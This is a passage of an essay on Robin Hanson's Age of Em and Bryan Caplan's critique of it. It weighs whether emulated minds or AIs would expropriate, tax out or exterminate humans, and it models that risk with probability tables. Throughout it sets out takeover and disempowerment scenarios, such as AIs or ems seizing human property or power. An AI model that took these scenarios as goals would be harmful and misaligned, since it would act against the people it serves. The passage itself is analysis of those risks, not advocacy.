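An AI or a clan that needs nobody else would also not have this fear. Assadi puts the risk of human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5 to 10% even if governments follow his advice, and perhaps twice that if they don't. He worries mainly about a single AI, or a well-coordinated society of AIs, that rapidly outgrows the rest of the economy.

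Social ties depend much more on ems being copies of people. A new em would remember its parents and friends, whereas an AI built from scratch would have none. But most ems would be copies of a few hundred people, so most humans would have no friend or relative among them. Friendships would also be tedious to keep up, because a kilo-em would experience a human's ten-second delay in answering a question as nearly three hours. Hanson also expects em society to divide between those who remember the human era and those who don't.

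Ems would retire because their copied brains age, while AIs would retire because newer models outcompete them. Either prospect could make an owner worry about how those who are no longer useful are treated, although an em could be surer that it would eventually retire.

Copies of human minds would be capable of human hatreds. Filan suggested that an AI trained to care about human values might be more likely to hate humans than one with random values, which Assadi found plausible but doubts. Assadi's example of Jackson shows how such feelings can override self-interest. Caplan expects employers to select ems so heavily for docility that the ems would pose no serious threat. Hanson thinks extreme submissiveness is implausible, and even docile ems might obey employers who were themselves ems.

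### Integration as policy

Hanson concluded in 1994 that the best way to keep the peace was to integrate uploads into society as fully as possible. They should live and work with ordinary people, and lend and sell to each other through the same institutions they use with humans. He advised against banishing them to space, the seas or "the attic" to spare people the shock. He thought it might be particularly unwise to impose especially heavy taxes on uploads or to treat them as property. The book also recommends mixing em and human institutions.

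Assadi's examples of slave revolts support the warning against treating ems as property. In the Third Servile War, rebel slaves crucified captured Romans, and in 1804 Jean-Jacques Dessalines, the ruler of newly independent Haiti, ordered the killing of the French who remained there. Assadi argues that slavery would divide AIs and humans into opposing sides, when the difference between them might otherwise have mattered little.

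Ems and humans could integrate more easily in finance than in daily life. They could use the same courts and own shares in the same firms, even if they could hardly hold a conversation with each other. But ems would do much of their business through clans, and Hanson thinks they might adopt new institutions, such as votes weighted by speed. Somebody would have to keep those institutions connected to the ones humans use.

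The advice also conflicts with some ways of keeping humans rich. A heavy tax on ems would give them a grievance against idle and mostly richer humans. Ems owned by humans, as Caplan expects them to be, would lose nothing if property rights collapsed. Ems that could save and invest would shrink the human share of wealth, but they would have their own property to protect.

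## Whether the arrangement could last

Reasons that restrain one generation of ems might not restrain the next hundred. Caplan's most serious objection, in his 2016 Econlib review, rests on this point. He supposes that each generation of ems has only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humans (taking their property without consent or fair payment). Since ems live through millennia in one human year, he puts the chance per human year at around 40%. Human dominance would then end within the lifetime of the first humans to meet ems, though ems would remember it as age-old.

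If the chance of expropriation in each generation is p, humans get through one generation with probability 1 − p and through n generations with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that they lose their property at some point is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Caplan's 40% figure requires about 100 generations a year. Kilo-ems experience a thousand years in one calendar year, so each generation would last only ten subjective years. Because Hanson's ems rarely have children, it is unclear how long a generation is, and the answer depends heavily on that length.

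| Length of an em generation | Generations per calendar year | Chance of loss in one year | Chance of loss in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 100 | 39% | 63% |
| 30 years | 33 | 15% | 28% |
| 100 years (a full em career) | 10 | 5% | 10% |

Caplan offers no evidence for the 0.5%, which he seems to have picked because it sounds small. For humans to have a 90% chance of keeping their property through 200 generations, the risk of losing it in each generation would have to be about 0.05%, a tenth of his figure. Even if each generation lasted only ten years, 200 of them would span 2,000 years of em experience, and few human governments have lasted 500.

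### Whether each generation is a new gamble

The formula treats each generation's risk as independent. But em generations would share laws, courts and clans, and many ems would live through several generations. Suppose there is a 95% chance that ems build good institutions, under which they never rob humans, and a 5% chance that they build bad ones, under which each generation has a 10% chance of robbing them. The first generation's risk is again 0.5%. Over 100 generations, the total risk is only about 5%, because humans would almost certainly be robbed under bad institutions, but there is only a 5% chance that ems build them.

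In his chapter summaries, Hanson gives some reasons to expect stability. Most working ems would be over 50 in subjective age, and older minds tend to prefer peace and commit fewer crimes. Courts could consult archived copies to learn what a suspect knew and intended. Ems would also agree to enter occasional simulations that they could not tell from reality, so an em invited to join a plot might suspect a test. And a thirty-year generation of kilo-ems lasts eleven calendar days, during which the economy grows by less than a third, so much less would change physically between generations than in thirty years of human history.

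Other features of em life suggest the arrangement might not last. Hanson thinks poverty makes war more likely, and that big cities lead to fewer small wars but more big ones. He also thinks strong central rulers would be more feasible, since a ruler could run faster than everyone else and fill sensitive posts with temporary copies of himself. Such a ruler could rob humans without persuading many others to go along.

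Caplan expects the risk to rise. In a shorter list of criticisms at Econlib (2016), he predicts that within a few generations ems would develop "a radically separate identity and social network", which could lead to genocidal conflict. Ems would vastly outnumber humans, who would hold most of the wealth and contribute nothing. If the risk began at 0.5% per generation and grew by 1% of its current value each generation, the cumulative risk over 100 generations would be 58%. If it instead shrank by 5% of its current value each generation, the cumulative risk would stay below 10% however long the era lasted.

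Humans would not hold most of the wealth for long in Hanson's scenario. In the earlier illustration, their share of the economy falls to about 6% after one year and 0.4% after two. As that share shrinks, ems would gain less from robbing humans, relative to the size of the economy. The temptation would be greatest at the beginning, when ems would still remember human friends and rely on human courts. Those ties would also weaken over time, and nobody knows whether they would weaken faster than the motive for robbery.

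### Hanson's reply and the docile em

In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson answers that he offered only a hope, and that he would have been remiss not to point readers to it. He adds that even if humans survive the em era, he can say little about what might happen afterwards.

Caplan replied at Econlib, "Never mind 'guarantees.'" He said his argument implied that ems would probably wipe humans out within a year, and he asked Hanson to explain what was wrong with it. The request was fair, because Hanson had defended the modesty of his claim without estimating the risk. But Caplan was now claiming more than he had calculated, since a 40% chance is less than even and people can lose their property without being killed. At 0.5% per generation, expropriation becomes more likely than not only after 139 generations. If each generation lasts thirty subjective years, that takes more than four calendar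 years, which is longer than Hanson expects the era to last.

The 40% is a criticism of Hanson's scenario rather than Caplan's own forecast, because it applies only if ems are as human as Hanson says. Caplan doesn't expect ems to attack anyone, since he thinks employers would copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who are content to serve. In Overcoming Bias' *My Questions For Bryan*, he says that if employers copied such people and treated them as slaves, at least 90% of Hanson's details would be wrong.

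Hanson cannot easily answer the criticism by saying that ems would be docile, because he rejects the extreme version of that claim. He points out that men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, yet we understand them well enough by analogy with ourselves. He expects ems to be somewhat more submissive than workers today, but he thinks the best guide to them is the few hundred most productive people alive. In his summaries, ems flatter their bosses, promote themselves and ask directly for what they want, as people who get and keep power do.

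Selection for docility could still reduce the risk, but it would have to cut Caplan's figure tenfold to give humans a 90% chance of getting through 200 generations. It would also have to work on the ems who give orders, whose jobs reward ambition.

### How landowners lost their position

Humans could also lose their position while everyone obeyed the law. They would enter the em era in a position similar to that of landowners before the Industrial Revolution, a small class that held most of the capital in most societies and controlled politics. Factories, canals and railways needed huge investments, which the landowners seemed well placed to make. Yet within a century or two they had become minor or irrelevant, and in many countries this happened without violence.

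Landlords could charge their tenants nearly everything they produced above subsistence because they knew roughly what each field would yield. They knew much less about factories. An industrialist knew better than they did what a site was worth to him, and landlords competed for his rent, so he kept much of the gain and reinvested it. Ems would similarly know more about em businesses than their human investors would, and any ems who kept part of the gains could build their own fortunes.

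A small loss of this kind would not matter much in so short an era. If the human share of the economy shrank by 1% each time the economy doubled, humans would still have 79% of their original share after 24 doublings. If it shrank by 20% each time, they would have less than 0.5% of it. The history of industry suggests the loss would be large, because most of the growth came from new firms in new sectors.

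Many descendants of aristocrats live better than their ancestors did because they have modern medicine and easy travel. They could also take jobs in the new economy, which humans in the em era could not.

Rich humans' spending might not win them much sympathy. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), imagines them as "a sort of doddering Neanderthal aristocracy" who pay more for a cheeseburger than it would cost to keep thousands of ems in luxury for life. He is sure some ems would want to kill them and take their property. But he suggests that retired ems might defend the interests of slow, rich people as effectively as AARP, the American lobby for older people. That suggestion is hard to reconcile with Hanson's description of retired ems as ghosts with little influence.

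### Taxes that price humans out

An em majority could dispossess humans through ordinary taxes. One candidate is the land value tax that the nineteenth-century economist Henry George proposed. Landowners would pay according to what the highest bidder would pay for the land, however they used it. A flat that houses one human might have room for several hundred racks of em hardware, and its owner would be taxed as if the racks were there. Taxes on energy or raw materials could have a similar effect on humans, because they need food and heat.

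Such taxes would bypass much of the protection that shared law gives humans. Ems could apply the same rate to everyone without fearing that they would be the next to lose their wealth, because ems need so little space. Retired ems would need even less than working ones.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) surveys taxes on capital, computing power, land, energy, consumption and wealth. It assumes that AI serves human interests and examines how governments could share the gains among humans. In its model, nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of physical capital such as computers and robots, so only policies aimed at that capital can reduce inequality for long. An em government could instead use the same taxes to take money from humans. A tax on returns from capital would apply to nearly all of their income.

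Humans might have little say in whether the arrangement lasts. Under the speed-weighted voting that Hanson considers feasible, a human would have a thousandth of a kilo-em's vote. He also thinks ems might allow the sale of votes and citizenship, which would let humans buy influence while they were still rich.

People whose investments are growing fast can afford higher taxes only if the taxes don't grow faster than the investments. In the earlier illustration, the economy grows sixteenfold relative to human fortunes in a year. If land values and the tax on them kept pace with the economy, a tax that initially took 1% of someone's wealth would take 16% a year later. People who owned little besides a house would be the first to have trouble paying.

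Humans could move away from the em cities. Ems want to live close together, and land far from their cities would carry a low tax as long as no em wanted it. But if the first em cities covered 100 square kilometres and their area grew as fast as the economy, they would cover all the land on Earth in 21 months. Taller and denser cities would delay this, but Hanson expects em growth to depend more on adding inputs than on innovation, so ems would eventually need the countryside too.

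Another reply is that groups often leave others alone even when they could profit from taxing them out of existence. Americans have not driven out the Amish, although other people could use Amish land more profitably. Unlike the retired humans, however, the Amish farm their land and sell what they grow, and their neighbours are not multiplying every month as ems could.

### Losing most of a fortune

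Caplan's formula treats expropriation as a single event that either happens or doesn't. Ems might instead take most of what humans own and still leave them rich. If human fortunes grew 256-fold in a year and a government then took 99% of them, people would still have about two and a half times what they started with. At the same rate of growth, they would recover the loss in ten months. If the government instead took half of all human wealth three times during the year, people would end the year 32 times as rich as they began it.

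Ems might stop there because humans would be cheap to keep. Even if supporting all humans in comfort cost as much as the whole world economy produces at the start of the era, the same cost would be only about 0.02% of output a year later. Even a weak form of the gratitude Hanson expects from ems might then be enough to make them pay it. Land is the main exception, since its price would rise as ems needed more of it.

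But once a government had shown that it could take half of humans' property, later governments could take the rest. Humans would be far too slow to organize against this, because a week spent deciding how to respond to a new tax would be about nineteen years for a typical em.

Heavy taxation seems more likely than extermination, because ems could get most of the money without a war or abolishing property. Many humans would still avoid poverty, provided they owned more than a house and the em government left them somewhere to live.

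### After the em era

A human who is 40 when the em era begins might live another forty years but would spend at most two of them in the world Hanson describes. Her retirement would depend mostly on what came next. Alexander suggests that the era could end with a catastrophic mistake, superintelligent AI, or something stranger. Hanson thinks human-level AI software, when it arrives, is very unlikely to suddenly take over the world from one small place.

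Even a gradual change to AI would make ems obsolete. Ems would then have to live on their property, as humans already did, and would want the AIs to respect it. Humans would gain a powerful ally with the same interest, but they would face the economy's new owners with a much smaller share of its wealth than they had when ems arrived.

Alexander fears an economy that eventually has no place for owners of any kind. Firms run by algorithms would borrow from banks run by algorithms and sell to other such firms, with no people left as workers, investors or customers. He regards the em era as an early stage of this process. He doesn't explain how people who already hold shares would lose them, although a continuing decline in humans' share of the economy would lead in the same direction.

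Some humans might prefer to become ems. Hanson told Klein that people should consider teaching their children to be "willing and ready to emigrate" to the new civilization. An emigrant could retire on very modest savings by running slowly. In Alexander's example, an em that would cost $100 a year to run at human speed costs ten cents a year at a thousandth of that speed, which is the interest on $10 at 1%. It would experience about nine hours a year, so the whole em era would feel like less than a day, and a war could kill it within what felt like minutes. A richer emigrant could instead pay to run at kilo-em speed and experience a thousand years in the first calendar year. The first scans would destroy the brain, though, so early emigrants could not go back.
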